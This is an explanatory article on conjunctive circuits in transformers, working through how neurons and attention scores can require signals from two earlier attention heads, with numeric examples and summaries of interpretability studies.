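# Conjunctive circuits in transformers, where a neuron needs signals from two attention heads

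## Attention heads, neurons and the sum they share

A conjunctive circuit is a part of a transformer in which a later unit responds only when it receives signals from both of two earlier attention heads. Transformers are the neural networks behind large language models, and attention heads are the parts that carry information from one word of a text to another. Work on such circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

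The name "Michael Jordan" shows why a network might need a unit that responds only when two signals are both present. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes each token at its own position. A unit that helps the model recall Michael Jordan's sport should respond to "Michael Jordan" but not to "Michael Smith" or "Keith Jordan", because neither half of the name is enough to identify the sport. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of lookup in a trained model in *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from the Google DeepMind interpretability team. The surname is present at the "Jordan" position from the start because it is the token itself. Attention heads in the model's first two layers copy the first name there from the previous position, and only then can a single unit respond to the pair. In a full two-head case, both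 pieces of information would arrive from other positions.

### What each component adds

At every token position, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream, a list of numbers whose length ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. It begins as the token's embedding, the vector the model has learned for that token, and each layer adds to it. A layer consists of a set of attention heads that work in parallel, followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) made up of neurons. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and at any depth it equals the embedding plus the output of every earlier component. Whatever a component adds stays there unless a later component cancels it.

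An attention head multiplies the stream at each position by a matrix, which gives a much shorter value vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers. It then takes a weighted average of the value vectors from the current position and earlier ones. A second matrix turns this average into a vector of full length, which the head adds to the stream at the current position. To calculate the weights, the head computes a query from the current position and a key from each position it can draw on. The dot product of the query and each key gives an attention score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. A head that puts nearly all its weight on the preceding token will carry information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan".

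Standard descriptions of the transformer concatenate the outputs of all heads in a layer and multiply the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that multiplying each head's output by its own matrix and adding the results gives the same vector. The heads in a layer therefore contribute to the stream independently, and each head's contribution can be examined separately.

An MLP does not move information between positions. Each of its neurons has a vector of input weights, and the dot product of these weights with the stream measures how well the stream matches the neuron's pattern. The neuron applies an activation function to this number. The simplest, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, and the common GELU is a smoother version of it. The result scales a second vector, which the neuron adds back to the stream. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*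 (2026) writes the whole MLP as a sum of these scaled vectors, one per neuron. Many recent models use gated neurons, which compute two weighted sums of the stream, pass one through the activation function and multiply it by the other. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) gives the formula.

Because of this design, attention heads usually move information between positions, and MLPs combine the information that arrives at each position. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of the Golden Gate Bridge. A head brings "Golden Gate" to the position of "Bridge", and an MLP combines the two into a representation of the landmark. They present this as an idealised case because features rarely correspond to single neurons. Features are directions in a model's activations that represent interpretable properties.

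### Why addition alone cannot make an AND

The number that a neuron computes before its activation function is its pre-activation. Because the stream is a sum, the pre-activation is a sum too, with one term for each earlier component:

z = b + w·e + w·h₁ + w·h₂ + … + w·m₁ + w·m₂ + …

Here w is the neuron's input weights, b is its bias (a fixed number learned in training), e is the embedding, each h is the output of an earlier head at this position, and each m is the output of an earlier MLP. A positive term makes the neuron more likely to respond, and a negative term makes it less likely. Elhage and colleagues derived this expansion for a one-layer transformer, leaving out biases and normalisation.

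Most transformers normalise the stream before each layer uses it, by subtracting the mean of its numbers and dividing by a measure of their spread. The subtraction is linear and can be folded into w. The division multiplies every term in the formula except the bias by the same factor, so it preserves the proportions between components. But that factor depends on the whole stream, so a head whose output is at right angles to w, and whose own term is therefore zero, can still shift the pre-activation by changing the spread.

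With the scale held fixed, the heads' contributions to a neuron's pre-activation simply add. If one signal raises the pre-activation by 1 when it carries "Michael", and another raises it by 1 when it carries "Jordan", the two together raise it by 2, whatever else is in the stream. If neither signal changed the pre-activation by itself, the pair would not change it either. This holds for any number of heads, so a response that occurs only for the pair has to come from a nonlinear step.

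The activation function is one such step. With a bias of −1, the pre-activation in the example is −1 when neither name is present, 0 when one is and 1 when both are, and ReLU turns these values into 0, 0 and 1. Google DeepMind's third post calls ReLU(is_michael + is_jordan − 1) literally an AND gate, though the process in the real model proved messier in the experiments that followed.

Elhage and colleagues found a limitation of one-layer models that lack this step because they have attention heads but no MLPs. If a head attends from "in" or "at" back to an earlier "keep" and raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". What the head adds depends on the token it attends to, so "keep" produces the same addition whichever preposition follows it, and the model cannot make "bay" conditional on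 "keep" and "at" together.

The other place a conjunction can arise is in the attention score of a later head. The score multiplies a query by a key, and earlier heads may have contributed to both, so their signals can be multiplied together. Beckmann and Queloz note that this product and the softmax after it give attention a selectivity like that of an activation function. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) studies attention alone, using a single layer of heads with no MLP, where the only non-linear steps are softmax and a threshold on the final output. It examines how many heads such a model needs to compute a given Boolean function, which maps true-or-false inputs to a true-or-false output.

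### Three ways to combine two signals

A conjunction is easiest to recognise when compared with the two patterns most similar to it. The table shows how an ideal unit responds to two signals, A and B.

| A | B | Conjunction (AND) | OR | Additive combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| present | absent | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| absent | present | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| present | present | 1 | 1 | 2 |

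All three units respond when both signals are present, so observing that case alone can't distinguish them. Only the AND unit fails to respond when just one signal is present. OR and addition differ only in the last row, where addition gives the larger response. Real activations are graded and rarely match any column exactly, so researchers often reduce the four values to one number, the non-linear excess.

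In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) apply the same scheme to whole components. A receiving component and its senders form an AND gate if the receiver affects the model's output only when all the senders are present. They form an OR gate if any one sender is enough, and an ADDER gate if each sender contributes separately.

### Taking components out and putting them back

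To find out which pattern holds, researchers change a model's internal values while it runs. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero or with its average over many prompts. Activation patching replaces it with the same component's output on a different prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, pair a clean prompt such as "The Colosseum is in" with a corrupted one such as "The Louvre is in", which differs only in the landmark. Noising copies corrupted values into the clean run and shows which components the model needs to keep its answer. Denoising copies clean values into the corrupted run and shows which components are sufficient to restore that answer. Path patching changes only what one component passes to another.

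Indirect object identification (IOI) is a common test case for these methods. The task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, gives the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes.

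That circuit contains no neurons. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs untouched in their main experiments. In a preliminary check, the model still did well when they removed any single MLP after the first, but failed when they removed all of those MLPs together. The best-known circuit in the field therefore shows how heads affect other heads, but not what any neuron did with their signals.

### AND gates, composition and synergy

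"Conjunctive circuit" is a description, not an established term. The usual terms in papers are AND gate, composition and synergy, which mean different things. Elhage and colleagues use "composition" to mean that an earlier head's output feeds the query, key or value of a later head, whether or not the later head also needs a second signal.

The sign of synergy depends on which state of the model the measurement starts from. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, starts from the intact model and ablates attention heads and a set of MLP neurons, separately and then jointly. It defines synergy as the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects. In an ideal AND gate, each separate ablation removes the whole response, so synergy is 1 − 2 = −1. In an ideal OR gate, neither separate ablation has any effect and the joint one removes the whole response, so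 synergy is +1. The paper interprets positive values as coupling and negative values as redundancy, which is the reverse of what ideal gates produce. Its one clear result, −1.806 for a model called AlphaMed-8B, would therefore be as consistent with heads and neurons that depend on each other as with ones that overlap.

In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) measure how much a component improves the prediction when they add it to each possible set of other components. Synergy is the largest improvement minus the improvement the component brings by itself, and redundancy is the improvement it brings by itself minus the smallest improvement. On this definition, an AND gate counts as synergy and an OR gate as redundancy. Applied to ten heads of the IOI circuit, the method separated redundant backup heads from pairs that work together.

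### What a list of important heads leaves out

Circuit studies often end with a list of components that matter to a task. Such a list does not show whether a head is necessary, whether it is sufficient on its own, or whether another head would take over if it were removed.

Heimersheim and Nanda use a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" to show how much the choice of method can affect which components are listed as important. One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron combines the two signals to produce the answer. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both embeddings as necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring either the head's output or the embedding of "Peace" alone gives the neuron just one of the two signals it needs.

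Backup heads distort the list in the opposite direction. In the IOI circuit, the heads that Wang and colleagues named Name Mover Heads copy the right name to the output. When the researchers ablated them, other heads that had contributed little began to do the same job. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports similar compensation for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Ablating the five clearest induction heads in each model removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the model's gain on repeated text. The loss was smallest in GPT-2-large, where a researcher who tested only those five heads might conclude that they hardly matter.

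Even sound evidence that a task needs a group of components may reveal little about the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. When the circuits consisted of heads and whole MLP blocks, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy only slightly more than ablating another task's circuit, by 0.7 percentage points with one discovery method and 5.4 with the other. Circuits of individual neurons were far more specific, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but they varied so much between examples that the neurons common to a task typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one prompt. General-purpose heads could still serve specific computations if later neurons responded to particular pairs of their signals. Li and Subramani's ablations remove whole sets of components at once, so they cannot show whether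 that happens.

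## How one neuron can require two signals

Suppose a ReLU neuron has a bias of −1.0, and attention heads A and B each add 0.7 to its pre-activation when they send their signals. Nothing else in the residual stream affects the neuron. With one signal, the pre-activation is −0.3 and the response is 0. With both, the pre-activation and the response are 0.4, so the neuron is an AND gate.

Changing the bias changes the result for the same two heads. At a bias of −0.5, each signal alone produces a response of 0.2 and the pair produces 0.9. The pair's response is still larger than the sum of the single responses, but either signal is now enough to activate the neuron. At a bias of 0, the single responses are each 0.7 and the pair's response is their sum, 1.4.

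A stronger signal from one head can also undo the AND. If the bias is again −1.0 but A's contribution grows to 1.2, perhaps because the head attends more sharply to the right token, then A alone produces 0.2, B alone produces 0, and the pair produces 0.9. The neuron no longer requires B, even though its weights are the same as in the first case. Whether a neuron acts as an AND gate depends on both its weights and the signal sizes, so it can be a strict AND gate on prompts where A's signal is weak but not on prompts where it is strong.

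Write a and b for the two contributions, and θ for the threshold that they have to exceed. A ReLU neuron is a strict AND gate when

a ≤ θ, b ≤ θ and a + b > θ.

Each contribution must be at or below the threshold θ, and their sum must be above it. This is possible only if both contributions are positive, which makes θ positive too, so the neuron is silent when neither signal is present. The threshold can be anywhere from the larger contribution to just under the sum, a range as wide as the smaller contribution. For two signals of 0.7, that is from 0.7 to just under 1.4. For signals of 1.2 and 0.7, it is from 1.2 to just under 1.9, so a bias of −1.3 would restore the AND in the last example. A second signal of only 0.1 would leave hardly any room for error.

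The threshold equals the negative of the bias only when the rest of the stream contributes nothing. If a third component adds 0.5 to the pre-activation, a bias of −1.0 works like one of −0.5 and the AND becomes partly additive. If it subtracts 0.5, even both signals together only bring the pre-activation to −0.1, and the neuron stays inactive. Elhage and colleagues point out that a weight on a dimension of the stream that always equals one can replace the bias. Many recent models have no biases in their MLPs, so a conjunctive neuron in one of them needs some other component to supply the threshold.

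Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, proposed the threshold mechanism for two-word phrases such as "social security". An attention head would bring "social" from the previous position and the embedding would supply "security", so only one of the two signals would come from a head. In Pythia, a family of open language models, they found single neurons that responded to "social security" but mostly not to either word in other pairs. The same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. Early layers had large input weights and strongly negative biases, as a layer full of threshold gates should. They interpreted this as a mark of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Their evidence on these phrases consists of activations and weight statistics, which do not identify the head that supplied the first word.

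### Why an OR takes two neurons

ReLU has a slope of 0 below zero and 1 above it, so the slope never falls as the pre-activation rises. A second positive signal therefore adds at least as much on top of the first as it would alone. In an OR gate, the second signal must add nothing once the first is present. A ReLU neuron can't do this, because if each signal alone takes it from 0 to 1, the two together take it to at least 2.

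The non-linear excess measures this. Google DeepMind defines it as the response to both signals, minus the responses to each signal alone, plus the response to neither. It is 0 for addition, 1 for an ideal AND and −1 for an ideal OR. When both signals contribute positively to a ReLU neuron, the excess is never negative.

Two neurons can produce an OR by subtraction. Let s be the number of signals present:

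OR = ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1)

As s goes from 0 to 2, the first neuron outputs 0, 1 and 2, and the second outputs 0, 0 and 1, so the difference is 0, 1 and 1. The subtraction happens in the residual stream if the two neurons add vectors that point in opposite directions. The second neuron on its own is an AND gate, so a researcher who recorded only its activation would correctly call it a conjunction but could still be wrong about the function that later components receive.

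One neuron is enough to produce an OR if the stream also contains a constant. ReLU(1 − s) responds only when both signals are absent, and subtracting it from 1 gives the OR. The neuron's own response is a NOR, so the argument about slopes still holds for its activation. Gurnee and colleagues note that with smooth activation functions, too, it is hard to treat medium and high inputs alike while distinguishing both from a low one.

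### Smooth activation functions

GPT-2 and Pythia use GELU in place of ReLU. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) defines it as x·Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The function is close to x for large positive x and close to zero for large negative x. In between, it curves smoothly and dips to about −0.17 near x = −0.75.

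With two signals of 0.7 and a bias of −1.0, a GELU neuron outputs −0.16 for neither signal, −0.11 for one and 0.26 for both. The output is still highest when both signals are present, but it isn't zero in the other cases. Larger weights sharpen the contrast. If the signals and the bias are all five times as large, the outputs become almost exactly 0 for neither signal, −0.10 for one and 1.95 for both, which is close to what ReLU would give. The large input weights and negative biases in Pythia's early layers would have this effect.

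The dip allows another kind of conjunction, which Google DeepMind raised as a possibility. If each signal contributes 0.75 and the bias is −1.5, the neuron's response is −0.10 with neither signal, −0.17 with one and 0 with both. The non-linear excess is 0.24, even though the response never rises above zero. An analysis that treats every negative activation as zero would miss this conjunction.

GELU can also produce a negative excess when the neuron is nothing like an OR gate. *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) gives GELU's second derivative as φ(x)(2 − x²), where φ is the normal density. The curve therefore bends upwards between −√2 and √2 (about ±1.41) and slightly downwards outside that range. If the pre-activation is 1.5 with neither signal, 2.2 with one and 2.9 with both, the excess is −0.04. A small negative excess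 measured in a GELU neuron may therefore come from curvature alone.

SiLU, also called Swish, is x multiplied by the sigmoid of x, which rises from 0 to 1. It has nearly the same shape but a deeper dip. *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (Huben and Morris, 2023) gives its largest distance from ReLU as 0.2785, at x = ±1.278. ReLU is zero for negative x, so the distance at x = −1.278 is the depth of the dip.

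### Gated neurons and multiplication

SiLU matters mainly as part of a gated design called SwiGLU. *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as the most widely adopted gated design in modern language models and gives Llama-3, Qwen3 and Mistral as examples. A SwiGLU neuron computes two weighted sums, a gate reading g and a linear reading u, and outputs SiLU(g) × u.

Suppose that head A contributes 0.7 to g and nothing to u, that head B contributes 0.7 to u and nothing to g, and that both readings are otherwise zero. If either head is absent, one factor is 0 and so is the response. With both present, the response is 0.47 × 0.7, or 0.33. The neuron therefore computes a strict AND without a bias or threshold. Raising A's contribution to 1.2, which made the AND fail in the ReLU version, raises the joint response to 0.65 but leaves the response to A alone at 0.

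The multiplication can supply the non-linearity by itself. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) tested several gated designs in T5, an earlier Google language model, with parameters and computation held equal. One was a bilinear layer, which multiplies the two readings and has no activation function. Its log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 1.648, compared with 1.677 for ReLU and 1.636 for SwiGLU. Shazeer offered no explanation for the gains.

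The gated AND has its own weakness, which is leakage. If the rest of the stream holds u at 0.5, A alone produces a response of 0.23 and the pair produces 0.56. A head may also contribute to both readings. In the bilinear case, with A contributing a₁ to the first reading and a₂ to the second, and B contributing b₁ and b₂, the excess is exactly

a₁b₂ + b₁a₂.

The other terms in the product each depend on at most one head, so they cancel. Background activity can break the strict AND without changing the excess. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, collect these cross terms for every pair of inputs in an interaction matrix, which they compute from the weights without running the model. In a small language model with bilinear layers, they used this method to find a circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next token after "not".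 For SwiGLU, the same algebra is only approximate, because SiLU transforms the first reading nonlinearly.

If each head contributes 0.7 to both readings, a bilinear neuron computes the square of the heads' sum. Its response is 0.49 to either signal alone and 1.96 to the pair, so it responds four times as strongly to the pair but doesn't require both signals. If head B's contributions are −0.7 instead, each signal alone still gives 0.49, but together they cancel and give 0. This is XOR, a response to exactly one of two signals. Pearce and colleagues describe XOR-like behaviour in bilinear layers trained on images.

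The weights of real models are compatible with the two-reading AND but don't show that it occurs. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared the gate and linear weight vectors of neurons in 12 models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. In most neurons the two vectors were nearly at right angles, so the neuron takes two different readings of the stream. Both readings may still concern the same thing. In one OLMo-7B neuron, both respond when the stream already represents "well" as a likely next word, and the neuron then promotes that word. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. It makes the neuron more selective, because readings along two vectors at right angles are both positive in only a quarter of the space of possible inputs, while two readings along the same vector would both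 be positive in half of it. The fact that a neuron multiplies two readings is therefore weak evidence that it needs two signals, and even weaker evidence that those signals come from two heads.

The sign of the response also carries information. When g is strongly positive, the response has the same sign as u, so the neuron adds its output vector when u is positive and subtracts it when u is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that gated neurons are approximately bilinear at high activations. They treat each neuron as two features, one per sign. The positive feature is most sensitive to the sum of the linear and gate weight vectors, and the negative one to the linear vector minus the gate vector. If an experiment averages over both signs, two real conjunctions could cancel out.

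A weakly negative gate reverses these signs, because SiLU dips below zero. With g at −0.7 and u at 0.7, the response is −0.16. Gerstner and Schütze found a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B where this seems to matter. Where "again" is a plausible next word, the gate reading is slightly negative and so is the response, and the neuron reinforces "again". When the response is positive, the neuron suppresses the word. They chose their example neurons for being easy to interpret, so the case shows that a model can use the dip but is little evidence of how often this happens.

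### One signal that blocks another

A head can also lower a neuron's pre-activation. Suppose A contributes 0.7, B contributes −0.7, and the bias is 0. A ReLU neuron then outputs 0.7 when A is present without B and 0 otherwise, so it computes "A and not B". In general, the threshold must be at least zero, and A's contribution must exceed it alone but not when B's negative contribution is added. If B contributed only −0.5, the neuron would still output 0.2 when both were present.

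This neuron requires A to be present and B to be absent, but its non-linear excess is −0.7, negative like an OR gate's. If "B is absent" counts as the second signal, the same four responses give +0.7, so the sign depends on which state of each input the experimenter calls "present". When both heads are sending their signals, removing B's output raises the response from 0 to 0.7, whereas removing either input of an ordinary AND gate lowers it. A search limited to heads whose removal lowers the neuron's response would therefore miss B.

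In a gated neuron, the blocking signal can act on the gate. Suppose the rest of the stream holds g at 2 and A contributes 0.7 to u, so the response is 1.23. If B then subtracts 6 from g, the response falls to −0.05, and no plausible increase in A's signal will restore it. This works only if something else keeps the gate open when B is absent.

Gerstner and Schütze interpret neuron 10972 in layer 30 of OLMo-7B as having this form, based on its weights and strongest activations. Its gate is positive when the stream does not already predict "when", and its linear reading is negative when time-related words are present. Together they produce a negative response that promotes "when". If the stream does not predict "when" and time-related words are absent, the response is positive and suppresses "when" further, so the neuron is more than an on-off switch for "time and not 'when'". The analysis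 describes what the stream represents at that point but does not trace either input to an attention head.

### Normalisation as an interaction

The examples so far kept the scale of the stream fixed. When the stream grows, normalisation shrinks every contribution to the neuron but not its bias. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, subtracts the mean and then divides by the standard deviation σ. RMSNorm, which Llama and many other recent models use, skips the mean subtraction.

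The first neuron received two signals of 0.7, with a bias of −1.0 and σ equal to 1. Suppose a third head writes a vector at right angles both to the neuron's weights and to the rest of the stream. If that vector is about 1.12 times as large as everything else combined, σ rises to 1.5. The two signals shrink to 0.47 each, and their sum of 0.93 is too small to overcome the bias, so the neuron no longer fires, even though the third head's own term in the pre-activation is zero. A SwiGLU neuron without a bias still computes the AND. Its two readings shrink by the same factor, which lowers its response to both signals from 0.33 to 0.13, but the response is still zero when either signal is missing.

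Normalisation can also make plain addition look like redundancy. Suppose σ is 1 without either head, and each head writes a vector as large as the rest of the stream, at right angles to it and to the other head's vector. Each head adds 1 to the neuron's weighted sum before division by σ. After division, one head alone contributes 1/√2, or 0.71, and both together contribute 2/√3, or 1.15. The excess is −0.26 before any activation function is applied.

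Early evidence that this matters came from ablation experiments. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied how later components compensate for the removal of a head. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the final normalisation amplifies what remains. They attributed a substantial share of the compensation, possibly 30%, to this effect. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, replacing its output with its output on unrelated text reduced the scale in 91% of cases, and replacing it with zero did so every time. These measurements concern the normalisation just before the model's output. The normalisation before each MLP works in the same way, but its effect on a given neuron would have to be measured separately.

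It is less clear whether models depend on the interaction. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the divisor with a fixed number in every GPT-2 model, one normalisation step at a time, fine-tuning the model as they went. The prediction loss rose only slightly, by about 0.03 for the largest model, GPT-2 XL, so the models could learn to do without a varying scale. But in the original GPT-2 small, the usual shortcut of treating the scale as constant gave estimates of attention heads' direct effects on the output that were off by 49% on average.

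Newer and larger models seem to use the scale more systematically. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a few fixed dimensions with very large values in the residual streams of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS. In models with this pattern, the learned weights that follow normalisation nearly erase those dimensions, with values such as 0.006 where the average is 1. The large values therefore increase the divisor but contribute little else, much like the third head above. When Qiu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with normalisation replaced by a function that acts on each number separately, its final loss was 0.259 higher. This fits with the GPT-2 result if a model needs rescaling while it learns but can adapt to its removal afterwards. However, the large values appear on most tokens whatever the input, so they are evidence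 of strong rescaling in general, not of one head blocking another on particular prompts.

### The responses that each mechanism predicts

The table shows how each type of neuron responds in the four conditions that an experiment can set up. Signals have a size of 0.7 unless the row gives another value. The excess is calculated from unrounded numbers.

| Mechanism | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Excess |
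|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, bias −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| ReLU, bias −0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | +0.5 |
| ReLU, bias 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0 |
| ReLU, bias −1.0, A at 1.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 | +0.7 |
| GELU, bias −1.0 | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.11 | 0.26 | +0.33 |
| Two ReLU neurons as an OR, signals of 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| SwiGLU, one head per reading | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | +0.33 |
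| Bilinear, both heads in both readings | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.96 | +0.98 |
| Bilinear, B with opposite sign | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0 | −0.98 |
| ReLU, bias 0, B inhibitory | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Addition followed by normalisation, signals of 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.15 | −0.26 |

Among the ReLU rows, the largest excess belongs to a neuron that fails the strict AND test. For a ReLU neuron with two positive signals and a threshold of zero or more, the excess equals the smallest of a, b, θ and a + b − θ, or zero if the last is negative. A positive excess rules out plain addition but does not show that the neuron is inactive when only one signal arrives. A negative excess is even more ambiguous, since an OR, an XOR, an inhibitory input and normalisation all produce one. An experimenter has to look at the four responses themselves to separate these cases.

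The first ReLU row and the SwiGLU row are both strict ANDs, so even the four responses cannot distinguish them, but varying the strength of the signals can. If both signals double to 1.4 and the scale stays fixed, the ReLU neuron responds with 0.4 to either signal alone and 1.8 to the pair, so it no longer requires both. The SwiGLU neuron still gives 0 for either signal alone, and its response to the pair rises from 0.33 to 1.57.

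## How a later attention head can require two signals

A neuron adds its inputs, so it needs a threshold or a gate to compute an AND. An attention score instead multiplies a query from the current position with a key from an earlier one. If one head has written to the current position and another has written to the earlier position, the score can depend on both signals.

Suppose head A adds q_A to the query, head B adds k_B to the key, and everything else in the two streams contributes q₀ and k₀. With normalisation held fixed, and leaving out a constant scale factor, the score is

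(q₀ + q_A)·(k₀ + k_B) = q₀·k₀ + q_A·k₀ + q₀·k_B + q_A·k_B

Only the last term depends on both heads, and it equals the non-linear excess of the score. It is large only when the two vectors point in similar directions, so both signals must be present and must match. If both heads write to the query, their contributions to the score add and the excess is zero.

### Query, key and value composition

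Elhage and colleagues distinguish three kinds of composition. Query and key composition change the later head's query or key, and so affect where it attends. In value composition, the earlier head's output becomes part of what the later head copies. If one head moves information from position 1 to position 2 and another moves it on to position 3, the pair acts like one "virtual" head linking positions 1 and 3. With the attention weights held fixed, value composition is linear, so it creates no interaction between two signals.

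In the IOI circuit, inhibition heads write a signal that steers the Name Mover Heads away from the repeated name, which is an example of query composition. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that scaling a single component of the inhibition heads' output could switch a Name Mover Head's attention from one name to the other.

### What an induction head needs

Induction heads are the standard case of key composition. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", an induction head helps the model predict "Sally" in two steps:

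1. At the position of "Sally", a previous-token head copies in the information that the token before was "Aunt".
2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head computes a query from the current token. This query matches the key at "Sally", so the head attends there and copies "Sally" to its output.

The score needs both the embedding of the second "Aunt" and the previous-token head's output at "Sally". If the previous-token head had written "Uncle", both signals would be present but wouldn't match. The identity of "Sally" matters only for the value. If the first sentence contained "Aunt Polly" instead, the head would attend to the same place and copy "Polly".

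This minimal induction head therefore depends on only one earlier head, because its other signal comes from an embedding. Elhage and colleagues describe a variant that would need two earlier heads. Some of their two-layer models developed a head that attends slightly further back than the previous token, presumably so that later heads can match longer sequences. In "dear Aunt Sally … dear Aunt", one head would copy "dear" to the second "Aunt" from one position back, and another would copy "dear" to "Sally" from two positions back. The later head would then compare the two copies.

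They found evidence for the basic mechanism in both the heads' behaviour and their weights. When the input was a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so that ordinary word statistics couldn't help, the induction heads still attended to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. The product of the previous-token head's output weights and the induction heads' query-key weights also had strongly positive eigenvalues, which suggests that this product matches identical tokens. In the model they analysed most closely, they reported significant composition only through keys, although they later corrected the diagram behind that comparison because of a software bug.

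### From scores to attention weights

Softmax exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. Suppose a head can attend to a source token, a resting token and ten other tokens. The source scores 2 when the query signal and the key signal are both present and 0 otherwise. The resting token always scores 1, because its key matches a constant part of the query, and the other tokens score 0. The last two columns show what happens if training multiplies every score by five.

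| Query signal | Key signal | Source score | Weight on source | Weight on source, scores × 5 | Weight on resting token, scores × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 0 | 7% | 0.6% | 93% |
| present | absent | 0 | 7% | 0.6% | 93% |
| absent | present | 0 | 7% | 0.6% | 93% |
| present | present | 2 | 37% | 99.3% | 0.7% |

The head behaves almost like a switch when the scores are large, but when they are small it spreads its attention widely even if both signals are present. Attention weights must sum to one, so without the resting token, the head in its "off" state would give each of the other eleven tokens 9% of its attention and write an average of their contents to the residual stream.

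The resting score also works like a neuron's threshold. Suppose two heads both write to the query, and each raises the source's score by 5. With a resting score of 7.5, the source receives 0.05% of the attention with neither signal, 8% with one and 92% with both, which is close to an AND even though the signals only add. With a resting score of 2.5, the figures are 4%, 87% and 99.9%, which is close to an OR. A single ReLU neuron can't produce the OR pattern, but an attention weight can because it levels off near 100%.

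After softmax, the two one-sided terms in the score have different effects. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the attention weights unchanged, so q_A·k₀ has no effect if k₀ is the same at every position. The term q₀·k_B raises only the source's score, so it can increase attention to the source without any signal from head A.

### When a resting head is off

Induction heads attend to the first token when they find no match. Researchers call a token that attracts attention from many positions an attention sink. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) points out that a head has an output of zero if it gives all its attention to a token whose value vector is zero. If the sink has a larger value vector, the head's output is not zero.

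In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found both kinds of sink. They trained a single head to output zero when its input had a positive component along a chosen direction, and to reproduce the input otherwise. When the output had to be zero, the head learned to attend to a token whose value shrank towards zero. In large vision models, some sinks also had very small values, and setting these to zero made little difference to the final representations. Other sinks had values of ordinary size and added much the same vector at many positions, and removing their contribution changed the final representations.

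An attention pattern alone therefore cannot show that a head is off. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) counts attention to sinks in the language model Mistral-7B as a head's "rate of abstention". That rate would be too high if some of those sinks carry information. Fesser and colleagues ran their causal tests on vision models, so the proportion of sinks that carry information in language models is uncertain.

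### Splitting a score into pairs of features

In a trained model, the query and the key each contain many signals. To separate them, researchers can use a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite the residual stream as a sum of a few interpretable features. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes out the resulting score, which, apart from the scale factor, is

Σᵢⱼ zᵢzⱼ(qᵢ·kⱼ) + Σᵢ zᵢ(qᵢ·k_b) + Σⱼ zⱼ(q_b·kⱼ) + q_b·k_b

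Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i at the query position, zⱼ is the strength of feature j at the key position, and the subscript b marks constant bias terms. Each term in the double sum requires a feature at both positions, while each term in the two single sums requires a feature at only one.

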